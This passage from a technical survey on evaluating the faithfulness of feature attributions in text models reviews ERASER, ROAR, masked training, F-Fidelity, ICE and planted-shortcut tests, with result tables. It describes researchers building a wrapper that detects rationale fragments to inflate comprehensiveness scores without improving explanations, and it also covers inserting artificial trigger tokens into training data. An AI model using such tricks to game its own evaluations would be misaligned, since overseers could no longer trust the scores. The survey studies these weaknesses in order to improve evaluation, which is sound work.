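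2. Each text yields three inputs: the full text, the rationale alone and the remainder. For the two fragments they also record which label the classifier predicted from the full text. With two labels, this makes five categories.
3. They train a second BERT model, the case detector, to recognise the category of an input.
4. A wrapper combines the two models. If the detector reports a full text, the original classifier answers. If it reports a rationale for some label, the wrapper gives that label a probability of 1. If it reports a remainder, the wrapper gives the label a probability of 0 and another label a probability of 1.

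Their example is a short review, "I like this movie. The acting is great." The classifier's confidence that it is positive is 0.7, and this falls to 0.4 when the rationale is removed, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapper keeps the 0.7 but changes the 0.4 to 0, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the highest value possible for that prediction.

The table shows the results on Movies, ERASER's film-review dataset. With their reversed sign for sufficiency, higher is better in every column.

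| Source of the highlights | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

The classifier's F1 score was 92.4 throughout. Comprehensiveness had more room to improve, because the original classifier's confidence still averaged 77.7% without the rationale. Random highlights had higher comprehensiveness with the wrapper than LIME highlights did without it. The detector correctly classified 85% to 94% of inputs, depending on the source of the highlights. On two other datasets, the wrapped model's F1 was sometimes lower, by at most 1.5 points, presumably because the detector misclassified some full texts as fragments.

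This proves that someone can raise the score without improving the explanation, since the wrapped model gives the same predictions and highlights the same words on full reviews as before. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary classifiers behave this way, because their training doesn't reward them for recognising a missing rationale. The trick also requires changing the model, so it is a serious problem for a leaderboard where entrants supply their own models, but a smaller one for a researcher comparing attribution methods on one fixed classifier.

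### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which retrains the network so that the damaged inputs resemble its training data. The experimenter computes an attribution for every training and test image, replaces the top-scored share of pixels with their mean value, trains networks from scratch on the altered images, and tests them on images altered in the same way. Removing the pixels that a good attribution scores highest should lower accuracy more than removing pixels at random.

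One experiment compared removing features with and without retraining the model, using artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information. The worst possible ranking puts the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, removing features in this order lowered accuracy quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 were gone.

In tests on photographs, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients did no better than random removal after retraining, and often did worse, though both had seemed to work without it. Two methods that combine attributions from many noisy copies of an image did far better. The test takes a lot of computation because it requires five training runs for each method and each share of pixels removed.

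Redundancy also makes the results hard to interpret. If accuracy stays high after removal, the removed inputs may have been useless, or other inputs may carry the same information. If "great" is masked in "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a retrained model can still learn the label from "liked". Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, therefore made the procedure recursive. They mask the top 10% of tokens, retrain the model, compute new attributions from it, and repeat with another 10%. Once "great" is masked, a faithful attribution should give "liked" a high score. On Diabetes, the hospital dataset with many repeated facts, the gradient tested as faithful only with the recursive version.

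Their summary score is the area between the accuracy curves for an attribution method and for random masking, as a percentage of the area that would result if the method's accuracy dropped immediately to its level on fully masked text. A score of zero means the method is no better than random masking, and a negative score means it is worse. The table gives some results for the BiLSTM of Jain and Wallace and for RoBERTa.

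| Dataset | Attention, BiLSTM | Gradient, BiLSTM | Integrated Gradients, BiLSTM | Gradient, RoBERTa | Integrated Gradients, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| IMDb | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |

Attention does well here, although it had correlated poorly with other methods on the same kind of model. On SNLI, Integrated Gradients is worse than random for the BiLSTM but the best method for RoBERTa, so a ranking found on one model may not hold for another. Some estimates are very uncertain. For example, the 95% interval for Integrated Gradients on Diabetes with RoBERTa runs from about 1 to 38.

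A more basic problem with retraining is that the experimenter tests a different model from the one the attribution explains. The earlier classifier, for example, labels a review positive because it contains "movie", and a faithful attribution marks that word. After the experimenter removes the word, a retrained model can learn from "gorgeous" and "witty" instead, so accuracy barely falls and the attribution looks poor. The recursive form would mark the adjectives at the next step, but that attribution would explain the new model. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their 2021 method evaluates an architecture and cannot evaluate a specific trained model.

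Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that an attribution map can get a good ROAR score without containing any information about the model. In their simplest example, the label always equals the first of two features, so a map that marks the first feature every time gets the best possible score. They also blurred the attribution maps of image classifiers. Blurring can't add information about a network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a second smoothing method improved it in 74.

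This is probably because blurred maps remove whole patches. On a set of bird photographs, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when half the pixels were missing at random and 28% when the missing half was a single block. Isolated pixels are easy to guess from their neighbours. Words are harder to guess this way, so the bias may be weaker in text, but Song and colleagues tested only images.

Retraining can also leak the label. If the experimenter masks "bad" in negative reviews, where it counts as evidence, the remaining occurrences will mostly be in positive reviews. A retrained model can learn that "bad" indicates a positive label, and its accuracy may go up. According to Madsen and colleagues, this can make an attribution look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

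### Masking words during training

Experimenters can instead include texts with missing tokens in the model's original training, so that they test the same model that people use. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every text to each training batch, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. Accuracy on texts with missing tokens rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal operators almost disappeared.

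The change had a large effect on the scores. The table shows LIME's comprehensiveness for BERT, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Training with masked copies |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| BoolQ | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.6 | 34.0 |
| FEVER | 33.9 | 22.1 |
| MultiRC | 39.8 | 28.6 |

Hase and colleagues conclude that high scores are easier to reach on unfamiliar inputs, where many choices of words can push the model's confidence to 0 or 1. Their sufficiency results on SNLI support this conclusion. For each sentence pair, they tried many random rationales and kept the best one. A model with ordinary training was on average 1.5 points more confident on that rationale than on the complete pair, much as Feng and colleagues had found, while a model whose training included masked copies was 15.4 points less confident.

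The lower comprehensiveness is harder to interpret. Training on inputs with randomly missing words rewards a model for using whatever evidence is left, so the model may learn to rely on more words. That alone would lower the highest comprehensiveness score the model could get.

Madsen and colleagues extended the approach in 2023. They left half of the texts in each batch intact and masked a random share of each remaining text, from 0% to 100%. They called the result a faithfulness-measurable model. RoBERTa kept its normal accuracy on 16 datasets, but training took up to about twice as many passes over the data. The larger version also sometimes failed to converge on two artificial tasks. On fully masked text, the models now did about as well as guessing the most common label.

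Masking words by attribution removes the most informative ones first, so the resulting texts differ from randomly masked ones. Madsen and colleagues therefore used a statistical test to check whether the model's internal activity on texts masked by each attribution method came from the same distribution as its activity on randomly masked texts. With masked training it consistently appeared to, except on a few datasets at 100% masking, but with ordinary training it often did not. Such a test can detect unfamiliar inputs but cannot prove that an input is familiar.

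They then masked 10% of the tokens at a time and recomputed the attributions after each step, as in recursive ROAR but without retraining. On SST-2, the L2 norm of the gradient scored 40.4 on their summary scale, and Integrated Gradients scored 45.3 when they ignored the signs of its attributions. Leave-one-out scored 54.9 without signs and 171.3 with them. Scores above 100 are possible because removing only the words that support a label can push the model towards the opposite label, which lowers accuracy more than masking everything does.

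Madsen and colleagues conclude that methods based on masking are the most faithful. They say this is to be expected because the model now handles masked text properly. But even when the model is familiar with masked text, these methods still have an advantage on any test that masks words.

The main drawback of masked training is that the model has to be trained this way, so the method can't test a classifier that is already in use. It is also designed for BERT-type models, which are pretrained with a mask symbol that text-generating models usually lack.

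### Fine-tuning a copy for the evaluation

A compromise is to leave the deployed model unchanged and adapt only a copy. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the copy on inputs with a random share removed, up to a limit $\beta$. These removals don't depend on any attribution, so they can't leak the label as ROAR's do. The same copy also works for all attribution methods, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each.

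During the test, the experimenter never removes more than the copy has seen missing. If the rationale has $s$ of the text's $N$ tokens and the plan is to remove a share $\alpha$ of it, the share actually removed is

$$\min\left(\alpha, \frac{\beta N}{s}\right).$$

For a text of 100 tokens with a 40-token rationale, removing half the rationale would take out 20 tokens, but a limit of 10% of the text allows only ten. The experimenter removes ten random tokens from the rationale, repeats this with other random choices, and records how often the shortened text still gets the right label.

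To check F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues made an attribution method worse in steps by adding random noise, so they knew the correct order of the versions. F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier removal scores on images, time series and text. Ordinary removal sometimes rated completely random explanations above ones that matched the known answer.

The limit keeps the inputs familiar but makes the test less demanding. If the 40 tokens state the same evidence several times, removing ten may change nothing. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, object that F-Fidelity tests the wrong model. They argue that testing the adapted copy shows whether a model would be faithful if it understood altered inputs, while an auditor needs to know about the model as deployed. They also say that fine-tuning takes hours for each configuration, while their own method takes minutes. Their method needs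 no training and compares every rationale with random ones of the same size. They accept that any intervention produces inputs the model wasn't trained on, so their method doesn't fully avoid the original problem.

EVAL-X, an earlier test, uses an evaluator trained separately on randomly masked texts. It scores a rationale by whether the evaluator can recover the label from the rationale alone. Hsia and colleagues found that it is easy to score well by highlighting the words in a review that are most typical, in the training data, of the label the classifier predicted. The evaluator's accuracy was 83.7% with ten such words and 92.4% with a hundred, almost the same as the classifier's own 92.5%. Apart from the predicted label, these rationales contained no information about the classifier. F-Fidelity should be less vulnerable to this because its evaluator starts as a copy of the model under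 study, but words typical of a label would probably sway the copy too.

### A definition with two conditions

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make familiar inputs part of the definition of faithfulness. They define faithfulness by two conditions, relative to a particular model, a set of interventions (such as masking any one token) and a tolerance $\xi$.

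- **Agreement.** The scores predict what the interventions do. If $\Delta \ell$ is the observed change in the model's output and $\hat{\Delta} \ell$ is the change implied by the scores, then $|\Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta} \ell| \leq \xi$ for every intervention in the set.
- **Validity.** The model's training included these interventions or explicitly prepared the model for them.

Leave-one-out with an untrained mask symbol meets the first condition because its scores are the effects of masking. It fails the second because those effects may be arbitrary. A gradient can fail the first condition even on familiar inputs, because saturation can make its scores far smaller than the effect of removing a word.

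Whether attribution scores are faithful also depends on which interventions are tested. In "The acting is superb and moving", where either adjective alone was enough for a positive prediction, leave-one-out scores perfectly predict the effect of removing each word but greatly underestimate the effect of removing both adjectives.

The 2026 paper meets the validity condition by building masking into pretraining. Its model, Steerling-8B, learns to restore text in which a random share of the tokens is replaced by a mask symbol, so a masked token is a normal input. Madsen and colleagues report that its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison doesn't isolate how masking affects performance, because Steerling-8B also has a component that links its outputs to human-readable concepts.

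The validity condition specifies which inputs the training must include, but what the model learns to do with them also matters. Hsia and colleagues' case detector was trained on rationales and remainders too, so their wrapped model would literally satisfy the condition. Random masking is safer because every masked text keeps its true label, so training pushes the model to use the evidence that remains.

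## Removal tests for models that generate text

A classifier gives one label per text, so a removal test only has to follow the probability of that label. A generator such as Llama makes a separate prediction for every token it writes, and each token it has written becomes part of the input for the next prediction. If $x$ is the prompt and the model writes the tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_T$, the probability of the whole output is a product with one factor per token:

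$$p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

Before removing anything, the experimenter has to decide which of the model's predictions to explain and whether to count the tokens it has already written as inputs.

### Choosing the output and the inputs

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If the question is what helped the model predict "noir" at that point, much of the answer is "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely. If the question is which English word accounts for the meaning of "noir", the answer is "black". The same attribution method can answer either question, depending on which tokens it scores.

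Nguyen proposes stating five choices with every attribution for a text-generating model: the number to explain (such as a probability), which output it concerns, what stays fixed, how the model generates text, and which features can receive a score. Three settings are common for models that generate text from left to right.

| Setting | Output to explain | What can receive a score |
|---|---|---|
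| Local next-token | One token | The prompt and the tokens generated so far |
| Prompt-conditioned | One token | The prompt only |
| Span-level | A whole generated passage | The prompt only |

In the last two settings, the generated tokens stay in the input but get no score. A removal test should match the setting by altering only the tokens that can receive a score and measuring the same number that the attribution explains. For a passage, this means altering the prompt and recomputing the probability of the original passage. Letting the model write a new passage would measure something different, and the new text might also paraphrase the original.

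Mixing up the settings can mislead a developer. Suppose a summary contains a fact that is not in the source document, and an attribution over the entire input puts most of the weight on the words the model had just written. The developer may conclude that the document did not contribute to the error, a mistake Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. The attribution shows what helped predict the next token. To find the passage that caused the error, the developer has to score only the document and hold the generated words fixed.

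Nguyen used Integrated Gradients to explain OLMoE-1B-7B's answers to 120 factual questions, with each answer limited to 16 tokens. The model's own generated tokens received 29% of the total attribution (ignoring signs), and the question received 25%. Another 36% went to formatting tokens, especially the one that opens every text. When Nguyen excluded the generated tokens, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed. The new and original rankings had a rank correlation of 0.63, and their top fives shared 56% of their tokens on average.

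The choice of which output number to explain matters about as much. Nguyen explained the same generated token through its logit (the raw score before the softmax), its probability and its log-probability. The correlations between the resulting rankings of prompt tokens ranged from 0.47 to 0.62. With a plain gradient, probability and log-probability would give the same ranking, because $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ multiplies every token's gradient by the same positive number. Integrated Gradients averages gradients over a path along which $p$ changes, so the two rankings can differ.

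The same experiments show that a method can violate completeness and still produce a useful ranking. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends a token to a few of many small subnetworks. The choice of subnetworks can switch as Integrated Gradients moves along its path, which makes the output jump in a way the gradients don't capture. With 200 steps, the scores missed their required sum by a median of 47% of the change in output. Holding the choice of subnetworks fixed reduced the error to 17%. Even without this change, the ranking beat random orderings on 91% of the generated tokens when Nguyen deleted the highest-ranked tokens first.

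### Soft removal

Zhao and Aletras proposed a gentler form of removal for classifiers in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*. Their test sets some of the numbers in every token's embedding to zero, instead of deleting the top-scored tokens. Let $s_i$ be a token's score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The test keeps each number in that token's embedding with probability $s_i$ when the aim is to keep the important content, and with probability $1 - s_i$ when the aim is to remove it. A token with a score of 0.8 keeps about 80% of its numbers in the first case and 20% in the second.

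This uses the full list of scores, so nobody has to choose a cutoff for the rationale. Zhao and Aletras also argue that the altered input stays closer to the training data because few tokens disappear entirely. That is plausible when few of an embedding's values are set to zero, but an embedding with 80% of its values set to zero doesn't correspond to any word.

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, adapted the test to generators. They found that the probability of one particular token, out of a vocabulary of many thousands, is too sensitive to be useful, because it often falls almost to zero after any damage. They compare the whole next-token distribution before and after instead, using the Hellinger distance,

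$$H(P, Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_{v} \left(\sqrt{P_v} - \sqrt{Q_v}\right)^2},$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. If $P$ is the distribution for the full text and $P_0$ the one for an input of zeros, the two scores are

$$\text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H(P, P_{\text{removed}})}{H(P, P_0)}, \qquad \text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max\left(0,\; H(P, P_0) - H(P, P_{\text{kept}})\right)}{H(P, P_0)}.$$

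The two measures correspond to comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and higher is better for both. The example below shows the calculation with invented numbers. It uses a vocabulary of just "Tokyo" and "Kyoto", and a text about a flight to Japan that ends "I was staying in the capital".

| Input | Probability of "Tokyo" | Distance from the full text |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.81 | 0 |
| Important content kept | 0.64 | 0.14 |
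| Important content removed | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Zeros | 0.04 | 0.63 |

Soft-NC is 0.33/0.63, or about 0.52, and Soft-NS is (0.63 − 0.14)/0.63, or about 0.78. For longer outputs, Zhao and Shan compute the scores at every fifth generated token and average them.

They used the scores to evaluate their own attribution method, ReAGent. It repeatedly replaces a random 30% of the tokens with predictions from RoBERTa and raises the importance scores of the replaced tokens when the probability of the target token falls. On six generators with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, ReAGent was the only method that consistently did better than random importance scores.

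### Why larger scores look better

Soft removal has a flaw that Huang and Chan identified in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. The scores determine how much of the text survives, so methods with different average scores face different tests. (Their version keeps or zeroes whole tokens, which makes the effect easy to count.)

Suppose two methods score the same four words. Method A gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which average 0.75. Method B gives 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.25. Both rank the words in the same order, but Soft-NS keeps on average three words for A and only one for B. A usually gets the better score because its output is closer to the original. A can also score better on Soft-NC, which removes on average three words for A and one for B. A method that gave every word a score of 0.99 would do well on both tests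 without distinguishing between the words.

The correction raises each method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the words:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

Keeping half the words requires an $\alpha$ of about 2.56 for A, whose scores become 0.76, 0.56, 0.40 and 0.27. For B, $\alpha$ is about 0.48, and the scores become 0.64, 0.56, 0.46 and 0.33. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and report the area under the curve.

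Their results for IMDb film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B show how much the correction matters. Value Zeroing, in the last row, scores a token by the effect of zeroing its representation inside the model.

| Method | Average words kept, original test | Soft-NS, original | Soft-NS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
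| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

Random scores ranked second on the original test and last after the correction, while the two methods that had ranked lowest moved to the top. The bias was harder to see on Soft-NC because random scores got 0.005 on the original test, about the same as the gradient methods.

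Averaged over three classification datasets and two sets of longer outputs, the corrected scores were as follows.

| Method | Soft-NC, Llama | Soft-NC, Mistral | Soft-NS, Llama | Soft-NS, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.919 | 0.520 | 0.487 | 0.454 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.517 | 0.505 | 0.460 |
| Gradient times input | 0.878 | 0.493 | 0.504 | 0.467 |
| Attention | 0.768 | 0.507 | 0.493 | 0.461 |
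| Value Zeroing | 0.766 | 0.516 | 0.495 | 0.463 |
| ReAGent | 0.761 | 0.502 | 0.459 | 0.419 |
| Random | 0.779 | 0.499 | 0.427 | 0.365 |

Every method beats random on Soft-NS, but no method is clearly best. On Soft-NC, Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, which combines attention with gradients, scores best on both models. Its lead is weak evidence that it is more faithful. On Llama, the lead comes from one dataset, BoolQ, where all the scores are far above 1 because the altered inputs changed the output more than an input of zeros did. Without BoolQ, Value Zeroing (0.568) and attention (0.567) would be ahead of Grad-ELLM (0.550). Huang and Chan also set the number of layers Grad-ELLM uses to whatever worked best for each dataset and model.

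ReAGent, which led in Zhao and Shan's comparison, falls below random on Soft-NC for Llama. Huang and Chan ran it with far fewer replacement steps to save time, so the correction may not be the only reason for the drop.

A more general worry is that the attribution methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan suggest this may be because the models need a lot of context to do the task at all, or because the methods put the most important words in the wrong order.

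The corrected test still depends on how the experimenter scaled the raw scores to lie between 0 and 1. Methods A and B rank the words identically, but their adjusted scores differ, with A's more spread out. Even halving all of one method's scores before the adjustment would change its result.

Other recent work uses Soft-NC and Soft-NS as Zhao and Shan defined them. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) uses both to measure the faithfulness of a new attribution method for generative models, and *Noiser* (2025) ranks methods by the sum of the two. Adding them doesn't cancel the bias, because a higher average attribution score can raise both.

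### What takes the place of a removed word

Most generators were not trained with the mask symbol, which is one of the mildest removal operators for BERT-type classifiers. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) measured how often different operators produce out-of-distribution sentences for Gemma-2b, a small generator. They counted an altered film-review sentence as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original sentences. The table gives the percentage of such sentences for the instruction-tuned version of the model.

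| Replacement for the top-scored words | Words chosen by gradient norm | Words chosen by KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | 19.9 | 81.4 |
| Unknown-word symbol | 97.5 | 99.8 |
| Mask symbol | 94.8 | 98.5 |
| Word kept, attention to it blocked | 80.9 | 74.1 |
| New words from a second language model | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Deletion did four times as much damage with one attribution method as with the other, so a removal test can affect two methods unequally even when it uses the same operator for both. A version of Gemma fine-tuned on the reviews was much less sensitive, with at most 2.3% for any operator.

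Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (last row) trained a second model, the editor, to fill gaps so that the sentence fits a given label. Their test masks the 10% of words ranked highest by the attribution, and the editor fills the gaps to fit the opposite label. If Gemma's prediction doesn't change, they mask another 10%, up to half the sentence. A good attribution should flip the prediction with few changes. For the fine-tuned model, the gradient norm needed 33.5% of the words on average and leave-one-out 35.5%, while KernelSHAP (44.1%) and Integrated Gradients (45.7%) did about as well as choosing words at random (44.6%).

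The rewritten sentences are fluent, but the editor can add evidence as well as remove it. If the editor changes "a good film" to "no good film", the prediction may flip although "a" contributed nothing to the original prediction. The test therefore favours words whose replacement can reverse the meaning, even if the model did not rely on them.

### Comparing a rationale with random ones

*ICE*, by Basu and Chakraborty, compares each rationale with random sets of words treated the same way. If a rationale scores no better than random words, a high raw score is little evidence that the rationale is good.

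The test first measures how much of the prediction survives when only the rationale remains. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for its prediction on the full text, $s(\emptyset)$ the score on an empty input, and $s(x_r)$ the score when the rationale $r$ stays and the operator changes all the other words. The normalised retention is

$$\text{NSR}(r) = \frac{s(x_r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}.$$

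Basu and Chakraborty illustrate this with the sentence "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". The score is 0.78 for the full sentence and 0.50 for an empty input. The rationale consists of the words "gorgeous" and "seductive".

- **Deletion** leaves "gorgeous seductive", with a score of 0.72. The retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79.
- **Replacement** fills the gaps with words from other texts, avoiding words that signal a label. This gives "gorgeous a seductive an", with a score of 0.61 and a retention of 0.39.

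The experimenter then draws 50 random sets of two words and treats them in the same way. The win rate is the share of these sets that retain less than the rationale does. It is 92% with deletion (46 of 50) and 68% with replacement. Basu and Chakraborty call a rationale faithful if its win rate is above 60%, weakly faithful at 55% to 60%, near random at 50% to 55%, and worse than random below 50%.

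A single short sentence can't provide much statistical evidence. The test's $p$-value is one plus the number of random sets that do at least as well as the rationale, divided by 51. For 46 wins in 50 draws (92%), this is 5/51, or about 0.10. If each word is one token, the sentence has only ten possible pairs, so about one random draw in ten is the rationale itself, which doesn't count as a win. Even a rationale that beat every other pair would win only about 90% of the time, so 92% is roughly the best result possible with this sentence.

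The main experiments tested seven generators with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and averaged results over 500 texts from each of four English datasets (SST-2, IMDb, e-SNLI and AG News). One attribution method used a gradient, and the other used attention weights averaged over all heads and layers. The rationale was the 20% of tokens with the highest attribution scores.

With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method were worse than random, and 14 of these used the gradient. On Llama 3.1, the gradient sometimes gave the highest score to the opening "a" and little or no weight to the adjectives. But "worse than random" is too strong for half of the 18, which had win rates between 45% and 50%, because 50% to 55% counts as near random. The clearest failure was the gradient for GPT-2 on e-SNLI, with a win rate of 29.5%.

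Attention did better than the gradient on SST-2 for all seven models, and in 19 of the 21 comparisons on the three datasets with short texts. Attention had agreed poorly with other methods in the correlation studies, so this result shows that low agreement is not enough to reject a method. It doesn't show that attention is a good explanation for these models, because its win rate on SST-2 was above 60% for only three of them and the comparison left out stronger methods such as LIME.

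Changing the operator usually did not change the conclusion about attention. The win rate crossed the 55% threshold in five of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. The table lists the win rates, in percent, for those five and for one combination in which the operators agreed.

| Model and dataset | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.1, IMDb | 52.5 | 75.3 |
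| GPT-2, SST-2 | 60.6 | 52.4 |
| DeepSeek, SST-2 | 62.2 | 53.9 |
| LFM2, AG News | 57.0 | 51.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3 | 77.5 |

The 44-point gap for Llama 3.2 is exceptional, possibly because e-SNLI asks how two sentences relate, and words from other texts may introduce a new relation. On long reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rate, perhaps because deleting 80% of a review does more damage than replacing that much with unrelated words. For GPT-2, masking was much worse than deletion or replacement. In a test on 100 SST-2 sentences, attention won 59.8% of comparisons when words were deleted and 12.9% when they were replaced with an unknown-word symbol.

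Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting at least two operators and treating a gap between their results as uncertainty about the explanation. That is sensible, but the prompt's wording also matters. When they reworded the prompt for GPT-2 on e-SNLI, the gradient's win rate ranged from 14.7% to 68.6%. GPT-2 labelled only about a third of the pairs correctly, as expected from guessing among three labels, so there may have been little consistent reasoning to explain.

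They also checked whether rationales that overlap more with human annotations win more often. On e-SNLI, the correlation between overlap and win rate was below 0.04 for each of three models. With roughly 350 to 490 texts per model, the check could have missed a weak correlation, but a strong one is unlikely.

### Removing sentences and reasoning steps

*ICE* also compares its framework with ERASER's on comprehensiveness, using the steps of a model's written reasoning instead of tokens. The comparison covers 120 configurations, from ten models, six tasks and two measures. The two frameworks disagreed about comprehensiveness in 44% of cases, and in 92% of these disagreements ERASER's score was high while the win rate was not. Removing almost any steps lowered the model's confidence, so random steps also scored well.

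This is a good argument for random baselines, though Basu and Chakraborty chose the 0.5 cut-off for a "high" ERASER score themselves. DeYoung and colleagues had also published random scores next to the others, averaged by dataset. The results can't be carried over to tokens. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-7B, the measure of whether the removed parts were necessary was 0.13 for tokens and 0.80 for steps on the same mathematics problems.

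Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, remove whole sentences from the prompt. They replace the highest-scored sentence with end-of-sequence tokens, then the next highest, and so on, while tracking the probability of the original output. A faster fall in this probability indicates a better attribution.

This test was used to evaluate CAGE, a method that traces influence through the generated text. Suppose a model writes an intermediate result and then an answer. Of the influence on the intermediate result, 80% comes from the first sentence of the prompt and 20% from the second. Of the influence on the answer, 50% comes from the intermediate result, 10% from the first sentence and 40% from the second. If only direct influence on the answer is counted, the second sentence matters four times as much as the first. CAGE also counts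 the influence that passes through the intermediate result, so the first sentence gets 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.50 and the second gets 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.50.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the direct versions of five attribution methods on Llama and Qwen models. CAGE did better in all 80 main comparisons, by an average of 11% on two datasets and 16% on a set of mathematics problems. This consistency suggests that the indirect route matters. However, the main tables do not include a random order of sentences, and runs of end-of-sequence tokens inside a prompt are unusual input.

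A sentence-level test can detect the indirect route only if it scores the model's intermediate steps. Suppose the experimenter deletes "Tom has 3 apples" from a problem but leaves the model's own line "3 + 4 = 7" in place. The final "7" will probably stay just as likely, because the model can copy it from that line. Scoring the whole generated passage should reveal a lower probability for the "3".

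## Planting evidence whose importance is known

In a removal test, the experimenter deletes words from a text and measures the effect, without knowing beforehand which words the model needs. An alternative is to train the model to rely on an artificial token, so that the experimenter knows the token is important. This test doesn't require deleting anything from the text, and the token appeared in the model's training data.

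### The protocol

Bastings and colleagues developed this idea into a six-step protocol for text classifiers. It is meant for a developer who suspects that a model has learned a shortcut, a simple rule that works on the training data but may fail elsewhere. For example, when a review contains a rating such as "7 / 10", BERT classifiers trained on IMDb reviews largely ignore the rest of the text.

1. Define a type of shortcut.
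2. Insert it. The experimenter copies random texts from the original dataset, adds the shortcut tokens at random positions and gives each copy the label that the shortcut dictates. These copies join the original training data, which grows by 20%. A separate test set contains only texts with the shortcut.
3. Train two models of the same architecture, one on the original data and one on the mixed data.
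4. Verify that the model trained on the mixed data relies on the shortcut.
5. Explain that model's predictions with each attribution method.
6. Score each method by comparing the top of its ranking with the shortcut tokens.

They used three types of shortcut, with artificial tokens that occur nowhere in the original texts.

| Shortcut | Rule |
|---|---|
| Single token | The token #0 means label 0, and the token #1 means label 1 |
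| Token in context | #0 and #1 have these meanings only if a third artificial token is also in the text |
| Ordered pair | The text contains both #0 and #1, and the one that comes first gives the label |

For the two-token shortcuts, one of the tokens is also inserted on its own into some of the original texts, with the label unchanged. Without these decoys, a model could learn the ordered pair by reading only the first token, and it would be unfair to expect an attribution to highlight both.

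It takes two results to verify that a model relies on the shortcut. On texts with the shortcut, every BERT model trained on mixed data reached at least 99.7% accuracy and every LSTM at least 99.8%. Models trained on the original data got 50%, which is chance, so the other words in those texts don't predict the label. Training on the mixed data lowered accuracy on the original test sets by at most 0.6 points on average. Bastings and colleagues also used texts in which the shortcut contradicted the original label, and the results were very similar.

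### Which methods find the shortcut

The two scores are precision at $k$ and mean rank. If the shortcut has $k$ tokens, precision at $k$ is the share of the method's top $k$ tokens that belong to the shortcut. Mean rank is how far down the list a reader has to go, on average, to find all the shortcut's tokens. Suppose the shortcut is an ordered pair of tokens, and a method ranks one first and the other eleventh. Precision is 0.5 and the rank is 11, while a perfect ranking would give a precision of 1 and a rank of 2.

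The table shows precision on SST-2. The gradient-based methods explain the logit, and LIME uses 3,000 altered copies of each text.

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
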